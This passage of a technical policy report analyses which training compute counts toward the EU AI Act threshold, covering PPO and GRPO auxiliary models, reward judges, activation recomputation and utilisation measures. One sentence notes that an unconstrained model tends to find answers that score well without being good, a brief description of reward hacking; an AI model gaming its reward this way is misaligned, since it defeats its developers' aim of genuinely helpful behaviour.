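Suppose Model M is learning to give more helpful answers. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a long-established method, each training step has five parts:

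1. Model M writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. A reward model reads each answer and gives it a score.
3. A frozen copy of Model M from before this training, called the reference model, calculates how likely it would have been to write the same answer. The further Model M has moved away from the copy, the more the developer deducts from the score.
4. A value function predicts, at each token, the reward still to come.
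5. The computer compares the actual reward with the prediction. It makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer did better than predicted, and less likely if it did worse. It also updates the value function so that its next predictions are closer.

The deduction limits how far the model can change, because a model that can change freely tends to find strange answers that score well without being good. The prediction provides a baseline for judging each score, since 7 out of 10 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one.

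*Tulu 3* (2024), a detailed report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the quantity to maximise as

r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

averaged over the model's answers. Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the model's probabilities π have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the size of the deduction. The developer trains the reward model beforehand on pairs of answers, so that it gives the preferred answer in each pair the higher score.

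### What each part costs

In the simplest case, all four networks have the same number of parameters and training uses each token once. The same forward pass of the value function then both supplies its predictions and begins its update. The table applies this case to Model M, with 2×10^11 tokens of reinforcement learning.

| Part of the step | FLOP per parameter per token | Model M's total | Does it count? |
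|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 2 | 2.8×10^22 FLOP | Yes |
| Scoring them with the reward model | 2 | 2.8×10^22 FLOP | Very probably |
| Running the reference model | 2 | 2.8×10^22 FLOP | Very probably |
| Updating Model M | 6 | 8.4×10^22 FLOP | Yes |
| Running and updating the value function | 6 | 8.4×10^22 FLOP | No |
| All parts | 18 | 2.52×10^23 FLOP | 1.68×10^23 FLOP counts |

The whole process takes 4% as much compute as pre-training, and the exclusion removes a third of the process's compute. Excluding all 6 FLOP for the value function is slightly generous, because Model M's update depends on the predictions from the forward pass. As with codistillation, a cautious provider would count the forward pass and exclude only the backward pass, which reduces the excluded compute to 5.6×10^22 FLOP.

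Developers often train several times on the same answers, since generating new ones is slow. With K rounds of training, the value function accounts for 6K of the total 6 + 12K FLOP per parameter per token. With four rounds, the setting for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, the value function's share would be 44%.

The value function can also be much smaller than the main model. Tülu's developers used a value function with 8 billion parameters for their 405-billion-parameter model to save compute. At that ratio, Model M's value function would take 1.7×10^21 FLOP instead of 8.4×10^22, and excluding it would make little difference to the compute count.

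Training the reward model takes very little compute. A reward model the size of Model M, trained on 2×10^9 tokens, takes 8.4×10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the value function's compute. Reward model training can take a larger share of the compute in small projects. According to *Tulu 3*, the 8-billion-parameter reward model took 9 hours to train, and the reinforcement learning run for the model of that size took 65 hours on the same number of chips. A longer run doesn't necessarily need a better-trained reward model, so this share should fall as reinforcement learning runs get longer.

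Preparing a reward model's training data can take more compute than the training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports this for process reward models, which score each step of an answer instead of only the result. If Model M generated 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each to train its reward model, generating them would take 2.8×10^21 FLOP, more than three times the compute for training the reward model. The rule on private synthetic data applies to data that "the model" is trained on, but these answers are used to train a different model, so the compute for generating them most naturally belongs to the excluded training of the auxiliary model. That compute would count if the developer also fine-tuned Model M on the best of the answers.

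### Whether running the auxiliary models counts

The exclusion covers only "compute used to train auxiliary model(s)", so running them falls under the general rule and very probably counts. Training needs their scores to determine how to update Model M's weights. The exclusion for evaluations is limited to processes that don't enhance the model's capabilities, so calling scoring a kind of evaluation probably wouldn't exclude it.

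Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion for frozen reward models. They would also count the reference model's forward passes, because its probabilities are useful only for training this model.

A total that leaves out such passes could miss almost all of the compute. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a model with 7.6 billion parameters learns to suggest ideas that help a frozen model with 32.5 billion parameters solve problems. To measure how good the suggestions are, the developers generate eight sets of them for each problem and run the frozen model 128 times on each set. A judge then checks all 1,024 answers. At the lengths given, generating those answers takes about 7×10^16 FLOP per problem, while writing the suggestions and training on them takes about 5×10^14. Even without counting the judge, running the frozen model takes more than 99% of the compute.

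### Methods without a value function

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the value function with a simple average. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the computer compares each answer's reward with the group's mean:

A_i = R_i − R̄

An answer with a positive A_i becomes more likely, and one with a negative A_i becomes less likely. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.) No network has to learn to predict rewards, so there is no value function training to exclude. With the other assumptions unchanged, the process takes 2+2+2+6 = 12 FLOP per parameter per token, all of which counts.

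Model M's countable total is therefore 1.68×10^23 FLOP with either method. This is a point in favour of the exclusion, because two developers who train the same model on the same number of tokens report the same figure whichever method they use. However, GRPO may need more answers, and so more tokens, to get a reliable average. If it needed twice as many tokens, its countable compute would be 3.36×10^23 FLOP, twice PPO's, although it would actually use only a third more compute than PPO.

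Developers also discard some of the model's answers. If every answer in a group succeeds or every answer fails, each A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its latest models, describes a filter that drops such groups before training. The compute used to generate and score them should still count, for the same reason as other discarded samples. If the filter dropped half of Model M's answers, the 12 FLOP per parameter per token would become 16, because the developer would generate and score two tokens for each one used in training.

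For some tasks, a short program can replace the reward model. Tülu 3's developers compared answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions, which takes negligible compute. They found that adding a reward model's scores to these checks made the results worse.

### The Tülu 405B case

Erben and colleagues tested their rules for auxiliary models on the direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage of the largest Tülu model. DPO needs neither a reward model nor a value function during training. It works directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a reference model's probabilities.

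To make the pairs, the developers collected answers from Tülu and a pool of other models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the answers, and the developers selected pairs with one better and one worse answer. Erben and colleagues list eight artefacts that this process needs or creates, and sort them mainly by whether another project could reuse them.

| Artefacts | Group | Compute added to the total |
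|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers, ratings, selected pairs | Reusable synthetic data | None |
| Pool of outside models, reference model | Models | None for training them, beyond Tülu's own earlier training |
| Reference model's probabilities, trained model's probabilities | Data specific to this model | All |

Only the last row and the weight updates add compute. The update takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and the reference model's forward pass takes 2, so with about 150 million tokens the total is

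8 × (405×10^9) × (150×10^6) ≈ 5×10^20 FLOP

The model's earlier training took roughly 4×10^25 FLOP, about 80,000 times as much.

Under the Commission's treatment of synthetic data, the compute used to write the answers could count toward the total, but it doesn't in this case because the Allen Institute published the data. Including it would make little difference anyway, adding 5×10^20 FLOP if models as large as Tülu had written four 500-token answers to each of 300,000 prompts.

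Erben and colleagues report that the average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Those scores are probably for the 8-billion-parameter model, because *Tulu 3* used that model in its experiment comparing these kinds of data. Some individual scores changed more than the average. For example, DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 31.5 to 42.0. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that techniques that use little compute can greatly improve particular abilities, and see this as a reason for the regulator to ask about such small uses of compute. The answers would be useful, but adding 5×10^20 to 4×10^25 would not make the total a better guide to what the model can do.

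The case study leaves out the stage after DPO, in which the developers used PPO with programs that checked the answers. This stage took 46 hours on 256 chips. If the chips were H100s, it used at most 4.2×10^22 FLOP, the total at peak speed. That upper limit is about 0.1% of the earlier training compute, but more than 80 times the amount in the case study.

### Judges that write out their reasoning

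An older reward model reads an answer once and produces a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before judging each answer. In the comparisons that *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes as relatively controlled, generative reward models were about five times slower. The gap was much larger when they wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens before the verdict.

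Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, call running a generative judge "a full LLM inference workload" and list DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 and Kimi-K3 among the leading models trained with such judges. If Model M's judge were the same size as Model M and wrote two tokens of reasoning for every token of the answer, scoring would take 6 FLOP per parameter per answer token instead of 2, and the countable compute would rise from 1.68×10^23 to 2.24×10^23 FLOP.

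A judge's total size can be a misleading guide to how much compute it uses. In one example that Zhao and colleagues measured, the judge has 30 billion parameters and the main model has 7 billion. But the judge is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters on each token, so it takes less than half as much compute per token as a forward pass of the main model.

Dense judges can take more compute than the training they support. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a story-writing model with 4 billion parameters, using judges with up to 14 billion. The judges read each pair of stories twice, with the order reversed, to reduce any bias toward the story that comes first. The largest judge therefore uses about 5.6×10^10 FLOP per story token on reading alone, compared with about 4×10^10 for writing the story, running the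 reference model and updating the story-writing model combined.

Xiaomi's grader examines up to 16 attempts at the same programming task together, inspects the code, runs tests and ranks the solutions that passed. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger model was 43.8% generating the attempts, 43.5% training and 12.7% grading. These are shares of money, and the shares of FLOP are probably different. Training takes three times as many FLOP per token as generation, but chips usually run much further below their peak speed when they generate text.

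The grader clearly contributed to the result. In a comparison on programming tasks with the smaller model, the attempts kept getting longer when the model was trained without the grader, and success rates stopped improving steadily. With the grader, success rates kept improving for the 52 steps shown. The Commission's exclusion covers training the grader, but the 12.7% went into running it.

For some tasks, an agent compares earlier attempts and writes a scoring guide, which the grader uses throughout training. Other developers could use the same guide, so it looks like a dataset under the reuse test of Erben and colleagues, and the compute for writing it would not count toward the total. The Commission's general rule has no exception for reusable material, so under that rule the compute would count unless the guide qualified as publicly accessible synthetic data.

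### When the auxiliary model is hard to separate

A developer can give Model M a second output, called a value head, instead of building a separate value function. The head may be a single layer with about 8,000 parameters, while both outputs share the other 70 billion. Correcting the head's prediction errors then changes Model M's own weights. The Commission says that compute directly contributing to the model's updates should be included, so these shared updates should count. A provider might think it can leave them out because the exclusion applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model", but that could remove most of the reinforcement learning from the total. Only the head's own updates, which take about 10^16 FLOP, can sensibly be left out.

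When Model M judges its own answers, excluding the judge's pre-training only avoids counting Model M's pre-training twice, as in self-distillation. The forward passes used to judge the answers still count. If the developer also trains Model M to judge better, those updates count too, because they change the weights of the model the developer will release.

A large general-purpose model can also score the answers. If the 400-billion-parameter parent from the distillation example read all 2×10^11 tokens, this would take 1.6×10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as all the countable compute in the table. Generating one token of reasoning for every token read would double that. The 4.8×10^25 FLOP used to train the parent would probably not be counted, because the Commission's examples of auxiliary models are reward models and value functions, and a general model that scores answers serves as a reward model.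 It would also be odd to count that training when the model provides only scores but exclude it when the model provides full logits.

In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images, for example, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The two models train against each other, and each improves because the other does. The rule that Erben and colleagues apply to interdependent models includes the training of both, but the Commission's wording seems to exclude the discriminator as an auxiliary model.

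Something similar can happen with language models if the developer keeps retraining the reward model on the main model's latest answers. Retraining a reward model of Model M's size on all 2×10^11 tokens would take another 8.4×10^22 FLOP, more than 1% of pre-training compute. The reward model would then be specific to Model M, with no obvious other use, so the case for excluding its training compute is weaker than for a judge that the developer trained once and froze.

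### How large reinforcement learning has become

In 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training, the reinforcement learning and related methods that teach models to work through problems, had grown about tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI thought reasoning training could soon use most of leading models' training compute.

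Estimates of how much compute R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used are uncertain. Epoch AI put it at one-fifth of pre-training, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives 3.75%, based on 100,000 hours on H800 chips. The lower figure appears to compare chip hours, not FLOP, but it fits better with DeepSeek's own cost figure of $294,000 for R1, since 100,000 hours at $2 an hour would cost about $200,000.

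Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, about 13 times the estimate for R1-Zero 21 months earlier. At the growth rate Epoch AI described, spending would have increased more than 10,000-fold over that period. The leading American laboratories may spend far more than Xiaomi, but tenfold growth every few months could last only while reinforcement learning was small compared with pre-training.

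MiMo-V2.6-Pro is also a real model in much the same position as Model M. It uses 42 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 7.6×10^24 FLOP, or 76% of the EU threshold. At $2 an hour for an H100 at peak speed, $2.6 million would buy 4.6×10^24 FLOP. Chips seldom reach half their peak speed in this kind of work, so reinforcement learning probably took less than a quarter of the compute used for pre-training. A larger reinforcement learning budget could take a model of this size over the threshold.

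Reinforcement learning budgets may grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula for how pre-training and reinforcement learning together affect results, and finds that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises as total compute grows. The paper extrapolates this from experiments and does not describe how companies actually divide their compute.

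Excluding the value function would change Model M's legal status only if the model went through a very large amount of reinforcement learning. With the 18 FLOP in the table, Model M would cross the threshold after about 2.9 trillion tokens if everything is counted. If the value function is left out, it would cross after 4.4 trillion, more than 20 times the number of tokens in the example. A developer using GRPO would also reach the threshold at 4.4 trillion tokens.

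### Whether the training of reward models should count

Epoch AI objects that regulators ignore the compute that goes into reward models, even though these models largely determine what reinforcement learning can achieve. Its main example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where OpenAI's system performed at gold-medal level. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier", a model for checking answers. Epoch AI says that current measures miss the compute used both to train and to run reward models. In the EU, this is true of training them, but the compute used to run them very probably counts.

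Experiments by Raychev and colleagues support the claim that training a reward model affects the capability of the model trained with it. They had a model write stories and used a separate model with 32 billion parameters to rate them on the Elo scale used for chess players. When the reward model judged stories without reasoning first, training it for the task raised the story-writing model's best rating from 476 to 961. Larger reward models of this kind also produced better story-writing models, even when the reward model was already larger than the story-writing model.

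But more training did not always help. Reward models that reasoned before scoring were more accurate on a fixed test, but in seven of eight comparisons, the writing models trained with them had lower peak ratings than those trained with simpler reward models. Some reasoning reward models taken from partway through training produced better writing models than the finished versions did, even though the finished versions were more accurate. These results come from small models and one kind of task, and most depend on a single judge's ratings. Still, they make it hard to believe that each FLOP spent on a reward model adds a predictable amount of capability to the main model.

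This supports the argument of Erben and colleagues that nobody can attribute a share of a helper model's training compute to improvements in the main model. However, the Commission doesn't require developers to do this for inherited weights, because it counts all the compute used to train them.

The attribution problem is most serious when a reward model starts from another large model. The 8.4×10^20 FLOP for Model M's reward model covers only its final training on preferences. If the developer built it from the 400-billion-parameter model, pre-training added another 4.8×10^25 FLOP, nearly all of which went into general abilities with many other uses. Counting that compute would put even a very small model trained with this reward model over the threshold.

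The Commission could, however, count the compute a developer uses to train a verifier specifically for its own models, while still leaving out the verifier's pre-training. If the developer used 2×10^24 FLOP to teach the 400-billion-parameter model to check Model M's proofs, it would know the amount and could easily report it. Counting this training would add almost nothing to the total for an ordinary reward model, but it would prevent a developer from moving a large part of its training compute into a verifier that is left out of the total.

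## Recomputing activations to save memory

The last item on the European Commission's list is arithmetic that the computer does twice during training because its memory is too small to hold the first result until it is needed again. This usually adds at most a third to the operations the chips carry out, which is enough to move some models across the threshold.

### Why the backward pass needs earlier results

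Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass. Suppose a network has four layers, each of which multiplies its input by a single parameter. If the input is 1 and the parameters are 2, 5, 2 and 3, the layers produce 2, 10, 20 and 60. If the right answer is 59, the output is 1 too high.

The backward pass starts at the top with this error of 1 as its signal. At each layer, the computer multiplies the signal from above by the activation that entered the layer to find how strongly the layer's parameter affects the error. It then multiplies the signal by the parameter and passes the product down to the next layer.

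| Layer | Parameter | Activation that entered | Signal from above | Effect of the parameter on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

The computer therefore needs the activations in reverse order (20, 10, 2, 1), so the earliest ones have to stay in memory longest.

In a large model they take up a lot of room. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, estimate that a standard transformer layer has to keep

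nd(34 + 5an/d) bytes

for one text of n tokens, where d is the layer's width and a is the number of attention heads. (Attention is the step that compares each token with earlier ones, and each head makes its own set of comparisons. The Casper here is Jared Casper of Nvidia, not the Stephen Casper who co-wrote the accounting principles.)

Suppose Model M has 90 layers, a width of 8,000 and 64 heads. For a single text of 8,000 tokens, its activations would fill about 2 terabytes, while an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers spread the activations over many chips, but those chips must also hold the weights and the training algorithm's records for each parameter. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), activations in large mixture-of-experts runs often take more memory than the weights and these records combined.

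### Deleting results and calculating them again

The computer can instead delete most activations and recalculate them when the backward pass reaches them. In the small network, it could keep only the input, 1, and the output of the second layer, 10. To work backward through layers 4 and 3, it runs layer 3 again on the 10 to get 20. For layers 2 and 1, it deletes the 20 and runs layer 1 again on the input to get 2. The last column of the table is exactly the same.

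This saves very little memory with four layers but a great deal with hundreds. In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) divided a network of L layers into k equal segments and kept only the results at the boundaries. The computer then has to store k boundary results plus the L/k results inside the segment it is working on. The sum k + L/k is smallest when k = √L, which gives 2√L. A network of 100 layers therefore stores about 20 results instead of 100.

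Recomputing activations adds roughly one extra forward pass. In tests by Chen and colleagues, memory for a 1,000-layer image model fell from 48 to 7 gigabytes, and training took about 30% longer. They credit earlier work on calculating derivatives by computer, where the technique was already known as gradient checkpointing. They also showed that repeatedly splitting the segments reduces memory for a model with L layers to about log₂ L results, or ten for 1,000 layers. That takes around ten forward passes' worth of arithmetic, and they didn't expect many people to use it.

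Korthikanti and colleagues noticed that some activations take up much more memory than others relative to the arithmetic needed to compute them. The main example is the comparisons between tokens, which in Model M account for about 1.8 of the 2 terabytes but only a small part of the FLOP. Selective recomputation deletes these results and keeps the rest. The researchers calculated that, for GPT-3, this saved 70% of activation memory and added 2.7% to the FLOP. The true increase appears to be smaller, because the repeated operations they list add up to only 0.9%, and their formula seems to count them three times.

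### What recent training runs do

Developers now tend to use full recomputation only for very long texts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters. Its pre-training needed no activation recomputation, but its reinforcement learning on long texts used full recomputation. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters. Its developers used selective recomputation throughout pre-training and switched to full recomputation when they fine-tuned it on texts of 256,000 tokens.

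The amount of compute added by "selective" recomputation varies widely. For the model in *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the developers recomputed part of the attention step and the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. They rejected full recomputation because it slowed training by several tens of percent. In a standard transformer, the feed-forward blocks account for about two-thirds of the forward pass, so repeating all of them would increase the total FLOP by up to 22%.

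Even on very long texts, developers try to avoid repeating the most compute-intensive operations. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports a test on 1,024 chips with texts of 262,144 tokens. Saving the results of selected compute-intensive operations while recomputing less intensive ones cut each training step from 28.9 to 26.9 seconds.

A report of "no recomputation" may not be literally true either. FlashAttention, the usual software for the attention step, recalculates the full table of comparisons during the backward pass instead of storing it. Engineers generally treat this as part of the software rather than as a separate memory-saving measure.

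### From 6PD to 8PD

Full recomputation adds a second forward pass to the usual forward and backward passes, so the chips carry out

2PD + 4PD + 2PD = 8PD

instead of 6PD. For Model M, the operations executed rise from 6.3×10^24 to 8.4×10^24 FLOP. The extra 2.1×10^24 wouldn't put the model over the threshold by itself, but it would reduce the room for other countable compute from 3.7×10^24 to 1.6×10^24. The version of Model M that learns from a parent's logits for 4 trillion tokens would go from 9.5×10^24 to 1.16×10^25.

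A training run of 8×10^24 FLOP would rise to 1.07×10^25 FLOP and cross the threshold without any other work. Any run above 7.5×10^24 FLOP would also cross it.

The usual effect is much smaller. If Model M's developer used full recomputation only for a final trillion tokens of long texts, the recomputation would add 1.4×10^23 FLOP, or about 2%, plus the repeated attention work. In reinforcement learning, only the update needs recomputation, because generating and scoring answers involve no backward pass. For GRPO, which has no value function, recomputation would raise the compute from 12 to 14 FLOP per parameter per token.

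### Two measures of utilisation

A developer that uses the formula 6PD never has to subtract recomputation, because the formula doesn't include it. The problem arises when the developer starts from hardware records. For that method, the European Commission gives the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is now the running time in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is the average "GPU utilisation". The annex doesn't define utilisation, and engineers use at least two measures of it.

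Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that one forward and one backward pass require, and divides them by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts all the operations the chips executed, including recomputation. With full recomputation, HFU is a third higher than MFU.

A test by Korthikanti and colleagues on a model with 530 billion parameters shows the difference between MFU and HFU. With full recomputation, MFU was 42.1%, which corresponds to an HFU of about 56%. With their own methods, MFU rose to 54.2%. The chips were about equally busy in both cases, but under full recomputation a quarter of their work repeated earlier computation.

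Suppose a developer trains Model M on 4,096 H100s for 50 days with full recomputation. The compute count depends heavily on which percentage the developer puts into the formula.

| Figure used for U | Value | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| MFU | 36% | 6.3×10^24 FLOP |
| HFU | 48% | 8.4×10^24 FLOP |
| The 50% assumed in the Commission's examples | 50% | 8.8×10^24 FLOP |
| Share of time the chips were busy | 95% | 1.7×10^25 FLOP |

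The second row includes all the recomputation that the guidelines let the developer leave out, and this cannot be seen from the calculation. But the error is within the Commission's 30% margin, which applies to the reported figure. The last row uses the number that ordinary monitoring software displays as "GPU utilisation". *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that this figure can stay high while MFU drops, for example when data transfer delays the arithmetic.

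Assuming 50% can also make the estimate far too high. Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, is close to a real Model M. *Apertus* (2025) estimates its training at 6.74×10^24 FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip, that implies a utilisation of 32%. Assuming 50% instead would raise the estimate to 1.07×10^25 FLOP, making the model appear to exceed the EU threshold. The low utilisation isn't unusual, since *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports an MFU of 20% to 33% for the successor of the same size.

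MFU is the right figure for the Commission's purposes, and developers commonly report it. The Beam developers state that their utilisation figures exclude recomputation. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) follows the same convention, which is built into the training library TorchTitan.

But MFU has an awkward property. Developers don't read it from the chips. They calculate it from the number of tokens processed per second and the FLOP that each token should need:

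MFU = (tokens per second per chip × 6P) / H

If the developer puts this into the Commission's formula, the peak speed H cancels out, leaving 6P multiplied by the number of tokens processed, which is 6PD again. The two methods then agree because they are the same calculation, so comparing them is a poor check on whether the developer has reported the right number of parameters.

Erben and colleagues overlook this when they define utilisation as MFU but describe hardware-based estimates as capturing all computation and providing a natural ceiling. An estimate based on MFU leaves out recomputation, so it can't be a ceiling on what the chips executed. An estimate based on HFU can, but it includes recomputation, which the count is meant to exclude. If Model M's developer took their geometric mean of 6.3×10^24 and 8.4×10^24, it would report 7.3×10^24, which includes about half of the recomputation.

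The choice of running time also affects the hardware estimate. Beam's pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, with an average MFU of 18% over the steps the chips executed. Using the full 21.9 days gives 4.7×10^24 FLOP, whereas the formula 6PD gives 3.3×10^24 for 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens. Most of the gap comes from crashes, restarts and time when the cluster was doing other work. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, only 77% of the running time went into steps that the developers kept. Counting only that time lowers the hardware estimate to 3.6×10^24, within 9% of the formula's result.

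### The same model with different amounts of memory

The small network supports the Frontier Model Forum's argument that recomputation doesn't make a model more capable. The recalculated 20 is the same as the deleted 20, so the parameters change exactly as they would have if the 20 had been kept in memory.

Recomputation depends on the software repeating the original calculation faithfully. Some training methods involve random choices. Dropout, for example, sets a random selection of activations to zero at each step. If the second forward pass made a different selection, the backward pass would mix results from two different calculations. *State-Aware Activation Recomputation with Replay Contracts and Selective Preservation* (2026) sets out what the computer has to restore, including the random choices and the versions of any values that have changed since the first pass. In its tests, all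 seven methods gave identical outputs when they started from the same random seed. There is no reason to expect a bug in this process to make the model more capable.

If recomputation counted, two developers could train the same 8×10^24 FLOP model and report different totals. The one whose chips had plenty of memory would report 8×10^24, while the one that used full recomputation would report 1.07×10^25 and take on the extra duties, even though its model would be no riskier.

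Some training software decides how much to recompute based on the memory available. The method in *Memory-Efficient Expert Routing for Distributed MoE Training* (2026) measures how much memory would be free under full recomputation. It then ranks the results it could keep by how much arithmetic each would save per unit of memory, and keeps the highest-ranked ones until the space runs out. If a developer moved the same training run to chips with more memory, the software would recompute less.

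Counting recomputation would also favour other ways of saving memory. A developer can move activations to the computer's main memory and fetch them later, which takes time but hardly any FLOP. A developer near the threshold would have a reason to choose that method even when recomputation would be faster.

It is less clear whether recomputation counts under the one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model. For Model M, the limit is 2.1×10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning on 4 trillion tokens requires 1.7×10^24, but with full recomputation the chips execute 2.2×10^24, which is over the limit. The list of exclusions covers only the cumulative total, so a strict reader could count the recomputation. That would be a mistake if the original model's figure came from 6PD, because it would compare executed operations with required ones.

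### What a developer could hide

Casper and colleagues list excluding recomputation among the practices that would let developers game the count. They don't explain how a developer would exploit it, and it is hard to think of a good way.

Recomputing more activations slows training but produces the same model. The saved memory may let a developer fit a larger model on its chips, but 6PD then includes the additional parameters. It could also allow training on longer texts, but their first forward pass and backward pass still count. Distillation is different because a developer can get a better student by moving compute into a parent model.

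A developer could still lie about how much it recomputed. Suppose its hardware records show 1.2×10^25 executed operations, and it used selective recomputation that added 1%. It could claim full recomputation, subtract a quarter, and report 9×10^24, which is below the threshold. This claim is easy to test, because the training software's settings show which layers were recomputed, and the total can be calculated directly from the numbers of parameters and tokens. Ordinary full recomputation can't account for more than a quarter of the executed operations, so a larger claim would need a very good explanation.

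A subtler trick would be to use the second forward pass for something new. The developer might deliberately make different random choices in it and train the model to give consistent answers in both passes. That would be additional training, and it should count. A workable test is that the second pass isn't recomputation if it gives the model anything to learn from that the first did not.

The exclusion may cover more than the Commission intended, because its wording, "recomputation of activations to save memory", doesn't mention the backward pass. When a model writes text, the computer keeps activations for the earlier tokens in a cache. While an agent waits for a tool, the computer may delete this cache to free memory and later process the whole conversation again.

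For a conversation of 50 turns with 2,000 tokens each, doing this at every turn means processing 2.55 million tokens instead of 100,000. At that ratio, generating 2×10^11 tokens in Model M's reinforcement learning would take 7.1×10^23 FLOP instead of 2.8×10^22. The extra work fits both the wording and the purpose of the exclusion, since the model would give the same answers with a larger cache. Developers have their own reasons to avoid this waste, and Reflection's software keeps each conversation on the same chip between turns to reuse the cache.

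### Other operations that the model does not need

Chips carry out several other kinds of arithmetic that a perfectly efficient system would avoid. The Commission's list doesn't mention them.

Casper and colleagues use the example of multiplications by zero, which dropout produces in large numbers. They argue that such operations should count because the hardware performs them and the technique often improves the model. They are right about dropout, because the zeros are part of the training method and stop the model from relying too heavily on a few activations. The formula 6PD already includes these operations, since it makes no deduction for activations that are zero.

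Zeros in the parameters are harder to account for. Some Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations with non-zero parameters. If Model M had this pattern throughout training, its pre-training would count as 3.15×10^24 FLOP instead of 6.3×10^24. A developer whose chips couldn't skip the zeros would execute twice as many operations for the same model, so the argument from comparability supports the lower figure for both. This rule would be easier to game than the one for recomputation, because a developer could train with all the parameters, set half of them to zero near the end and claim the lower figure for the whole run. The lower rate should apply only to the steps in which the parameters were zero.

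In mixture-of-experts models, developers often add blank entries, called padding, so that each batch has a size that the chips handle efficiently. The model learns nothing from padding. 6PD leaves it out if D includes only real tokens, but hardware counters include it.

Steps that a developer repeats after a crash are probably the largest item. Beam's pre-training had 103 recoveries, and each time the developers reloaded the last saved weights and repeated any steps completed since. If Model M lost and repeated 5% of its steps, the chips would execute another 3.2×10^23 FLOP. None of the lost updates are in the finished model, so a provider has good grounds under the general rule on contribution for leaving out the lost steps, even though the exclusion for recomputation doesn't cover them.

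## How American laws and research databases treat the same compute

Providers can check the Commission's list to see what they may leave out of their EU total, but American laws have no such list. Most set a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and define what counts in a sentence or less. Researchers trying to work out which models these laws cover usually rely on a database with its own counting rules.

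### What the definitions include

President Biden signed *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), better known as Executive Order 14110, in October 2023. It required companies to report on any model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. (For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the limit was 10^23.)

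The definition doesn't say what "trained using" includes. Pistillo and Villalobos thought it was unclear whether even fine-tuning counted, so a developer might train a model to just below the threshold and then keep improving it with fine-tuning. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, about the level at which they saw a measurable gain in performance. The total would then jump at that point. If pre-training took 9×10^25 FLOP, 1.3×10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning would leave the official total at 9×10^25, but 1.4×10^25 would raise it to 1.04×10^26.

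Epoch AI instead reads the order as counting pre-training and post-training compute together, but not synthetic data. The wording allows either reading, but the difference no longer matters in practice because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Two federal rules were based on the same threshold, and neither is in force. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in 2024 but never finalised it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how the AI Diffusion Framework, one of the Biden administration's last acts, put requirements on "controlled models" above 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in 2025. A later executive order by President Trump asks agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities for deciding which models to cover, which would avoid counting compute.

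California's legislature tried to be more precise in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model. A model fine-tuned with less was only a "derivative" of the original.

The cost condition would have made a model's status depend on factors that a count of operations leaves out. At $2 an hour for an H100, 10^26 operations cost about $56 million at peak speed and $140 million at 40% of peak, so an efficient developer could have stayed below $100 million. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's peak speed, the cost at 40% would have been $70 million. Full activation recomputation would have raised the cost, since the developer also pays for the hours spent recomputing.

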